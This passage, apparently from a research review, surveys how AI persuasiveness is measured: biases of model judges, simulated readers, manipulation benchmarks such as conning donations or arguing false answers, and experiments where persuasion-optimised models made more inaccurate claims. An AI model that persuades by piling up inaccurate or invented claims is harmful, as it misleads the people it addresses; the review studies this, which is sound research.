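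*Length bias* is a preference for longer texts regardless of content. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), but they tested only one set of instructions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the longer answer means the same as the shorter one. Judges that handle both images and text were more vulnerable to the added length than to a change of order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

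A judge model's preference for longer arguments may be accurate, because longer texts often persuade people more too. A judge that ignored length could therefore predict readers' reactions less well. The useful test is whether the judge favors length more than readers do.

*Self-preference bias* is harder to isolate, because a model's own text may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent score from the score a judge gives its own text. If a model gives its own script 4.5 and the independent score is 4.1, the bias is 0.4. But the independent scores come from several other strong models, so the method cannot detect a preference for machine-written prose that all the models share. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares judges with human ratings instead, which avoids this problem but brings back the expense of human raters.

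Judges also respond to the date and source attached to an answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) varied these labels and found that judges favoured answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950, and answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person. A persuasive text can include such labels itself, for example by attributing a claim to "recent research by leading experts".

### Agreement with people on debate speeches

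Sternlicht and colleagues asked 23 models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that a speech was a good opening speech for its side. The human raters had answered the same question. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches. The rest came from older programs, including IBM's Project Debater and a version of GPT-2, an early language model.

To compare models with people, the researchers took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and replaced one of them with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining person as closely as the original rater had, and Qwen-72B agreed slightly more closely. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse, but so did o3, one of the most capable models at the time.

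People disagree so much about persuasiveness that judging it as well as one person does is a low standard for a model. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while a model judge agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs. Comparing those two figures favors the model, because a majority's choice is less noisy than one person's. But the model's 72% is also higher than the average share of raters who sided with the majority, which was 65%.

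The models in *Debatable Intelligence* ranked the speeches much as people did but used the scale differently. Qwen-72B exaggerated the gap between good and bad speeches, giving the experts' speeches about 4 points, as people did, but GPT-2's about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Some of the agreement on order must come from easy comparisons between experts' speeches and GPT-2's, so the agreement is weak evidence that the models can rank two good speeches.

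The researchers then had five of the best judges rate 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the experts' speeches. Two of the judges came from companies other than OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.1, so self-preference alone can't explain the result. But the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favored this style, and they had no human ratings of the new speeches to compare with the judges' ratings.

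### What readers like and judges miss

Hu also had three students of computer and data science rank the five methods' arguments on 30 propositions, without knowing which method had written each argument. They preferred ARGUS overall, as the model judge did. The students agreed only weakly with each other, with a Kendall's tau of 0.24, which means that two students put a given pair of arguments in the same order about 62% of the time (ignoring ties).

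In their written comments, the students called one method's arguments "correct but rigid" and liked the analogies and vivid narration in another's. Hu concludes that model judges give more weight to complete structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence, while people may also value narrative, naturalness and the experience of being persuaded.

This conclusion is plausible but tentative, because Hu reports no count of the reasons that the students and the judge gave. The study may even understate the difference, because its instructions told the students to consider structure, coherence and devices such as quantitative evidence. ARGUS also revises its drafts to raise the scores that a model gives them for persuasiveness, coherence and factual accuracy. This would help it with a model judge whether or not readers care about the same things.

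### Simulated readers and real changes of mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared simulated readers with real ones on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite replies and mark any that change their view. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models played the poster, read the replies one at a time, and decided whether each had changed their view.

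The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50%. Their kappas with the real outcomes were 0.08 to 0.18. Some of the errors are unavoidable, because a reply is labeled unsuccessful in the data even if it changed the person's mind after further discussion. One stranger's reaction is also hard to predict. The study doesn't show how well people would do at the same task.

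The wording of the task made a big difference, more than noise in the data can explain. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that the argument had changed the person's mind in about 80% of cases when it played the person who wrote the post, but in only about 20% when it predicted that person's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models gave this answer less often as observers.

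The models also responded to different features of the replies than people did. People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, while the models favoured replies with similar vocabulary. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time, although the data contain only about 60 such replies.

These differences affect how to interpret results like Hu's. On posts from the same forum, GPT-5.4 gave ARGUS's arguments lower persuasion scores when more of their sections relied on emotion (a correlation of −0.31). Hu attributes this to the audience, but it could instead reflect how GPT-5.4 judges arguments. *ARGUS* also concludes that its gains lead to "genuine stance shifts in audiences", but leaves a comparison with people's actual changes of mind to future work.

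### Nine tests with seven different winners

A developer who wants to know which model is most persuasive also has to choose a task. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automatic tests on the same fifteen models. They used GPT-4o in tests that needed a model judge and GPT-4.1-mini in tests that needed a target to persuade. They also measured each model's general ability with a knowledge test and an instruction-following test.

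| Test | The model's task | What decides the score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Simulated listener's stated view | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Simulated listener's intentions | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Program trained on human choices | 0.58 |
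| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a codeword without noticing | Fixed rule and model judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Overcome resistance to a harmless request | Model judge | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con someone into donating money | Dollars donated | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Argue for a false answer | Simulated reader's answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a group debate | Other debaters' answers | Not calculated |

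Seven models came first on at least one test. Excluding Mislead Debate, which gave unstable results, the average Spearman correlation between two rankings was 0.25 across the other eight tests. Correcting for measurement noise raised it to 0.29, but researchers often expect at least 0.7 from two measures of the same thing. The agreement came mostly from weak models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five most advanced, which are the main focus of safety rules.

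Refusals explain part of the disagreement, because a refused attempt scored zero. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two tests but refused to play MakeMeSay at all. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but on False Claim it corrected the false answer in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A model can therefore score low on such a test because it is unwilling to manipulate people, even if it is able to.

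Leaving out direct refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34. The type of task seems to matter too. The five tests of open persuasion correlated moderately with each other (0.56), while the three stable tests of manipulation showed almost no correlation with each other (0.03) or with the other five (0.06). With only eight tests, this pattern is not statistically significant after correction for the many groupings the researchers tried.

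Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score on one task is little evidence of persuasiveness in general. They could compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on only one test, Rationale, which they adapted from Elaraby and colleagues' study of explanations. The verdicts matched 77% of the time (kappa 0.62), which is good for such a subjective question. None of the nine tests checks whether a persuasive text is faithful to a source file.

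### Judging support without seeing the sources

Touché, a yearly competition for software that works with arguments, ran a debating task in 2025 that does include faithfulness. Programs debated a simulated user on 100 topics, with five replies of at most 60 words on each. They had to base their replies on arguments retrieved from a fixed collection. People then marked each reply on four yes-or-no criteria, which Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025* defines roughly as follows:

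- *Quantity*: the reply contains at least one argument, and no more than one of each type of attack and defence.
- *Quality*: the reply follows from the retrieved arguments.
- *Relation*: the reply fits the conversation and opposes the user.
- *Manner*: the reply is clear and precise.

Quality therefore tests faithfulness, despite its name. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026), GPT-4.1 had the best overall average of six language models. Its replies met the standard for Quantity 95% of the time and for Relation 82% of the time, but for Quality only 17% of the time. The other five models scored between 2% and 31% for Quality. The organisers' simple baseline program scored 100% for Quality, presumably because it repeated retrieved arguments, but only 32% for Relation.

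The same six models also acted as judges, and on Quality they all did worse than a judge that approves everything. Their F1 scores were 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for approving everything. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash approved about 88% of the replies. Of those it approved, 18% were faithful, compared with 24% of all replies, so the replies it approved were less likely to be faithful than the ones it rejected.

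The baseline program probably explains much of this. It seems to have written an eighth of the replies but about half of the faithful ones, and most of its replies did not fit the conversation. A judge that marked down such replies would have marked down many of the faithful ones.

The judges also had little chance of doing well, because the prompt printed in the paper gives them the topic, the user's argument and the reply, but not the retrieved arguments. They could judge only whether a reply sounded well supported. Even seeing the retrieved arguments might not have been enough, since *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify.

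Using more judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In one debate, the user said that the Earth is round, and GPT-4.1 agreed when it was supposed to disagree. The human annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, but all six model judges passed it on all four. Miyaguchi and Johnston found that the judges' Quality scores correlated strongly with one another, so their consensus is weak evidence that they are right.

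### How a judge can distort the link

Suppose a model judge's persuasiveness scores have a correlation of 0.6 with how much evidence a summary *appears* to contain, while readers' scores have a correlation of only 0.2. Suppose also that nothing else that influences either set of scores is related to faithfulness. The results then depend on where the apparent evidence comes from:

| Source of the apparent evidence | Its correlation with faithfulness | Judge's persuasiveness and faithfulness | Readers' persuasiveness and faithfulness |
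|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the file | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Mostly invention | −0.5 | 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30 | 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.10 |

In the first case, the judge's scores make persuasive summaries look more reliably faithful than they are for readers. In the second, the scores make persuasion look more dangerous than it is. The scores can also miss a real link. If readers distrust a summary that admits no weaknesses but the judge doesn't mark it down, the scores won't show that this distrust gives readers some protection.

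The risk is greater when the same model rates both qualities. In an example from another field, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves matched model judges' ratings of their behaviour, but not human ratings of the same behaviour.

In *ARGUS*, GPT-5.4 rated persuasiveness and factual accuracy in a single reply, and the judge's printed instructions mention no sources. Hu compared five writing methods across three models and three datasets. In seven of the nine comparisons, the same method scored highest on both persuasiveness and accuracy, which would happen about twice by chance. That method was always ARGUS, which searches for evidence, so its arguments may really have been more accurate. The judge also did not simply give the same score twice, since with GPT-5-mini as the writer, a method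 called Self-Refine ranked last on persuasiveness on all three datasets but first or second on accuracy.

A direct test would have a model judge and human readers rate the persuasiveness of the same summaries without access to the files. Other people would check the summaries against the files for faithfulness. If the judge's ratings correlate more strongly with faithfulness than the human readers' ratings do, the judge exaggerates the link between persuasiveness and faithfulness.

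Researchers could find out why by writing three versions of each summary: one with real figures from the file, one with equally precise invented figures, and one with no figures.

- If the judge and the readers both rate the invented version as highly as the real one, the judge is a fair stand-in for readers who are easy to fool.
- If only the readers rate the invented version lower, the judge misses a defence that readers have.
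- If removing the figures lowers the judge's ratings much more than the readers', the judge gives too much weight to the appearance of evidence.

Each summary would need many readers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, agreement between people had an alpha of only 0.118. If a single reader's ratings are about that reliable, noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 between persuasiveness and faithfulness to about 0.10 with one reader per summary, and to about 0.25 with fifteen. With one reader per summary, the link could therefore look much weaker for readers than for a model judge just because the judge is more consistent.

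## Measuring changes in belief and behaviour

Ratings from readers or model judges estimate how convincing a text seems. Finding out whether it changes minds takes an experiment, which usually has four steps:

1. Everyone rates their support for a policy from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person to a text, a conversation or a control task.
3. Everyone rates their support again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average change from the average change in each of the other groups.

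Suppose average support for the 30 km/h limit starts at 50 in three groups. It rises to 57 among people who read a summary, 62 among people who discuss the limit with a chatbot, and 52 among people who chat about gardening. Subtracting the gardening group's 2-point rise gives an effect of 5 points (7 − 2) for the summary and 10 points (12 − 2) for the conversation about the limit.

Without the control group, all 7 points would appear to be an effect of the summary. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, warns that a change between two measurements may not be an effect of the text, partly because answering a question once can change how people answer it the second time. Random assignment is just as important. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Taber and Lodge let students choose which arguments about gun control to read, and concluded that balanced information had made both sides more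 extreme. Coppock criticises the experiment because the students mostly chose arguments from their own side, so they may simply have moved towards what they read.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Three were about political opinions and one was about donations. The control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics, so just talking to a chatbot can't explain the results.

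### Dropouts, politeness and fading effects

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but *attrition*, or participants dropping out, can make them differ by the end. Between 3.5% and 5% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants left after meeting their partner but before giving a final answer. In two of the experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI conversations than the human ones.

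*Lee bounds* show how much the difference in dropout could have biased the comparison. Suppose 97 of 100 people finish the AI conversation and 94 of 100 finish the human one. The researchers remove the three people with the highest final support from the AI group and repeat the comparison. If those three were 30 points above their group's average, the average falls by about 1 point (3 × 30/94). Removing the three lowest instead gives the opposite extreme. The AI's lead stayed above zero even in the worst case.

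A *demand effect* occurs when people guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because nobody has tried to persuade its members, so they feel no pressure to agree. Comparing two persuasive texts, or an AI persuader with a human one, is safer because both groups feel similar pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't tell people whether their partner was human.

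Follow-up surveys also help, because people have little reason to stay polite for months. Coppock finds that a third to a half of the average effect remains ten days after people read or watch something persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months, and about two-thirds of those from the political experiments answered. Among them, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human conversations had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

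Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please can hardly explain effects that last for months. That argument is good for the remaining 1.9 points but much weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been real changes of mind that faded, politeness, or some of both.

### Opinions and actions

Researchers can also measure what people do, such as donating money or signing a petition. These actions take more commitment than moving a slider, so politeness probably affects them less. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by an overlapping team, tested eight chatbot strategies for getting people to sign petitions. It reports that all eight worked, from emotional appeals to plain information about the issue, and that their effects were fairly similar in size.

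Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that effects on opinions and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at producing action. By contrast, an older paper, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compares results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and finds that the versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Opinion change may therefore predict fairly well which version of a written message will produce more action, but predict poorly which chatbot strategy will.

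### How well ratings predict effects

Ratings would be a cheaper alternative to experiments like these if they predicted the results. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message's effectiveness and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement noise. They took this as support for using ratings to test messages before a campaign. At that correlation, ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes (0.41²).

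Even that figure is about people rather than messages. It shows that someone who rates a message highly tends to hold a more favourable attitude, but a campaign needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating changes more minds. Suppose three people read summary A and three others read summary B:

| | Ratings out of 10 | Changes in support | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
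| **A** | 9, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 1 | 7 | 5 |
| **B** | 8, 6, 4 | 11, 7, 3 | 6 | 7 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between ratings and changes is 0.83. But summary A has the higher average rating and the smaller effect, so anyone who chose a summary by its ratings would choose the less effective one.

This can happen in practice because ratings depend heavily on what readers already believe. Coppock finds that people rate evidence against their own view as worse, but still move in the direction of the evidence about as much as everyone else. In one experiment, Americans read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Democrats liked the idea much less than Republicans did, but the article moved both groups by similar amounts.

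The evidence suggests that ratings are a poor guide to which of two messages is more effective. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of them, a rate he could not distinguish from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks by rating and by effectiveness was about −0.05.

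Later work has defended ratings. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with advertisements against vaping, reported in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself relies on ratings, the advertisements that people found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. So ratings carry some information about effects, at least for some messages, but one trial with one kind of advertisement is not enough to overturn the results of 151 comparisons.

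Researchers also disagree about why people's ratings of a message correlate with their attitudes. A high opinion of a message might help to change someone's mind, or people might call a message persuasive because it has just persuaded them. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports that two surveys of about 200 people each favoured the first explanation, but both measured everything at one time, which makes it hard to establish what came first. A third possibility is that people who are already close to changing their minds both rate the message highly and change soon afterwards, whatever the message says.

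### Why single texts are rarely compared

The obvious alternative is to measure the effect of every text directly, but this takes an enormous number of readers. The usual formula for comparing two texts is:

people per text = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's answers spread around the average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment *80% power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Answers on a 0–100 scale might have a standard deviation of 25. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes:

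2 × 7.84 × 625 / 1 = 9,800 people per text

Detecting a 6-point difference between a text and a control takes 9,800/36, or about 270 people per group. Showing that a text works at all therefore takes far fewer people than showing that it works slightly better than another one.

Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of people a study needs. If their first and second answers have a correlation of *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8, it falls from 9,800 to about 3,500.

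Most differences in persuasiveness between texts are probably small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 ways to vary a message, such as whether to tell a story, and found that these choices made little difference on average. They stress that two messages can both be persuasive even if one is barely more persuasive than the other.

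Researchers therefore usually compare models or prompts. If two prompts produce 100 texts each and 35 people read each text, each prompt has 3,500 readers. That is roughly enough to detect a 1-point difference between the prompts, but 35 readers are far too few to show much about any single text.

The same arithmetic explains why hardly anyone has measured whether more faithful summaries have larger or smaller persuasive effects. Suppose the true effects of different summaries have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.30 with faithfulness. With 100 readers per summary, and taking their earlier answers into account, the standard error of each measured effect is about 1.5 points. Noise then accounts for more than two-thirds of the variation between measured effects, and the measured correlation shrinks to about 0.17. Researchers would need about 280 summaries and 28,000 readers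 to detect it with 80% power, and they would also have to check every summary against its sources.

Writing a faithful and a distorted version of each summary and comparing the two sets would take much less work. But this would measure the effect of the chosen distortions, which may differ from those that models produce on their own.

### AI against human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem of small differences by comparing kinds of persuader. In the political experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policies by text message, typically for 14 minutes, with either a human persuader or one of several leading AI models. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000 in every group except the random online workers. The researchers instructed the models to provide information, the approach that had worked best in earlier experiments.

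| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

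The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

No individual clearly beat the AI. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. However, the method pulls each estimate towards the group average, and the elite debaters had only about 18 scored conversations each, so it could miss an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

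The AI had a very large speed advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. People couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the AI that gave replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

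The limits also cut the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also seemed unable to tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

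These results suggest that AI is more persuasive when it packs in more information, whether or not the information is true. They don't prove this, because nobody randomly assigned the number or accuracy of the claims. The experiment with the slower AI used random assignment, but it changed length, delay and number of claims together. An automated program checked the conversations for factual accuracy against the web, not for faithfulness to a file.

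In the donation experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is right, the ratio would be about eleven at the low end of that range and a little over two at the high end. The lead itself is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Neither group's effect on a new donation was detectable about four and a half months later. The canvassers worked by text, and the result might have been different face to face.

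### Seven earlier comparisons

A year earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, and its results suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. It compared them using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point on a 0–100 scale.

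The studies behind the average disagree, and chance does not explain about 76% of the variation in their results. The models were also older, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and two of the 12 results measured how effective people thought the messages were rather than any change in belief. A tie in 2025 therefore does not contradict a large lead in 2026, especially as most of the 12 results came from single written messages and the later experiments used fast conversations.

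Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether format matters. It made no significant difference when analysed alone. In a statistical model that also included the topic and the AI model, single messages did worse by 0.49, which would be a large effect. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the statistical model may be fitting noise, since it estimates six numbers from 12 results.

Their table of studies gives a more specific reason for doubt. All the GPT-3 studies used single messages and all the Claude studies used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, and its two conversation results came from political debates while its two single-message results came from written health stories. Their statistical model can separate the effect of format from that of topic only if the gap between health and politics in the GPT-3 studies also applies to GPT-4.

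Each result compares AI with people, so the 0.49 concerns how AI's performance relative to people differs between conversation and text. It also can't show whether a conversation changes more minds than a text, which a writer of summaries might want to know. If switching from a text to a conversation made AI and human persuaders more persuasive by the same amount, the difference would be zero.

### Single texts and conversations

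An argumentative summary is a single message, so results from conversations may overstate how persuasive it is. Noels and colleagues cite a large experiment in which one AI-written message moved opinions on policy by about 6 points, roughly half the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI conversations. The two experiments used different models, so the difference between their results does not isolate the effect of format.

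Some single texts move opinion much more. Rand Paul's article shifted views by half a point to a full point on a 1–7 scale, equivalent to about 8 to 17 points on a 0–100 scale. That is in the same range as the AI conversations, although the article was about 1,000 words long and Coppock considers 5 points more typical.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared a chatbot, an essay and a game. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said that the issue had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. The formats did not differ significantly in how much people said they had changed their intentions or their belief that the recommended behaviour works. All of these results are people's own reports of change, and nobody in any group reported a change in the opposite direction, so politeness may have affected the answers.

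Conversation may have an advantage partly because the AI writes more. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI wrote 294 words a reply, or about 1,900 words in an average conversation. The slower version wrote only about 350, the length of a short brief, and still had an effect of nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the full version. Cutting more than 80% of the words removed only about 30% of the effect. This suggests a short text could also persuade quite well, but the slower AI could still answer each person's objections, which a summary cannot do.

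Speed also matters much less for a written summary, because a human writer can spend a week on it before anyone reads it. If the AI's lead over experts comes mostly from how fast it can produce information, a careful human writer should be able to match it in a single text. The AI would still be far cheaper, and experts are scarce. Even the slower AI had about twice the effect of the random online workers.

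Summaries can also reach people who would never agree to a 14-minute discussion. Noels and colleagues describe research that found chatbots about as persuasive per person as video advertisements made by humans, but harder to use on a large scale because getting voters to talk to them costs so much. A text with half the effect of a conversation would change more minds if more than twice as many people read it.

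## Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

The 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders suggested that AI persuades largely by supplying a lot of information quickly. In an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and examined whether the models' information was true. They found that the changes that made models most persuasive usually made them less accurate.

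In the study's three UK experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The headline figure of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 people who took part more than once.

Some people read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9, and conversations with the same models moved it about 3 points more than the messages did. The researchers checked the accuracy of the conversations only, so their accuracy results don't directly apply to written arguments.

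### Counting and checking 466,769 claims

The fact-checking had four steps:

1. GPT-4o read each of the 668,823 messages that the models had sent and listed the fact-checkable claims. It found 466,769.
2. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).
3. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.
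4. They worked out the share of accurate claims in each conversation and averaged these shares for each model or prompt. Conversations without any claims dropped out of this average.

This procedure measures factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a source, because the models had no source file and the checker compared their claims with whatever it found on the web.

Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate. To test the procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 messages. The software's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of the fact-checkers' scores. The fact-checkers agreed with each other less closely (0.67), so the software did about as well as could be expected. Its counts of claims also matched theirs closely (0.87).

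The researchers chose test messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get than in the real task. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made fewer and more accurate claims than the newer commercial models. The test can't rule out that the software gives obscure statistics low scores because it can't find them online, which would exaggerate the inaccuracy of models that use many of them.

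Accuracy is also harder to compare across the three experiments than within one. The August 2024 GPT-4o was accurate 80% of the time in the second experiment and 89% in the third, and GPT-4.5 was accurate 70% of the time in the second and 81% in the third.

### What made the models more persuasive

*Post-training* is the training a model receives after it has learned from an initial, very large collection of text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of post-training for persuasion on two open Llama models. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised their persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

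The second method used a *reward model*, a program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, gained the most. Its effect rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which made it about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

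The reward model helped commercial models less, adding 0.63 points on average. The developers' own post-training had a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size.

Model size mattered too, but less. Among models with the same post-training, those trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.83 points more persuasive. Across all models, the researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase would add 3.2 points, less than OpenAI's update did. Personalisation added 0.43 points. In personalised conversations, the models had information about the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases their age, politics and education.

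The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and most of the others described a strategy from research on persuasion.

| Strategy in the prompt | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
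| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in persuasion. Information density, the number of claims in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. People were also more persuaded under the prompts that left them feeling they had learned a lot.

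However, the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model more organised or more direct, and either could persuade people. The strategy of showing that others agree was an exception to the pattern, as it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was no more persuasive. The kind of claim apparently matters as well as the number.

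### How far accuracy fell

Asking for facts and evidence made every commercial model in the third experiment more persuasive and less accurate:

| Model | Prompt | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Others | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% |
| | Facts and evidence | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Others | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% |
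| | Facts and evidence | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | Others | 10.5 | 8.3 | 82% |
| | Facts and evidence | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% |
| Grok 3 | Others | 9.0 | 13.0 | 73% |
| | Facts and evidence | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% |

The prompt for facts and evidence told models to present high-quality information, so they became less accurate without any instruction to mislead.

Two of the changes in training lowered accuracy. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points, while the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.2 points.

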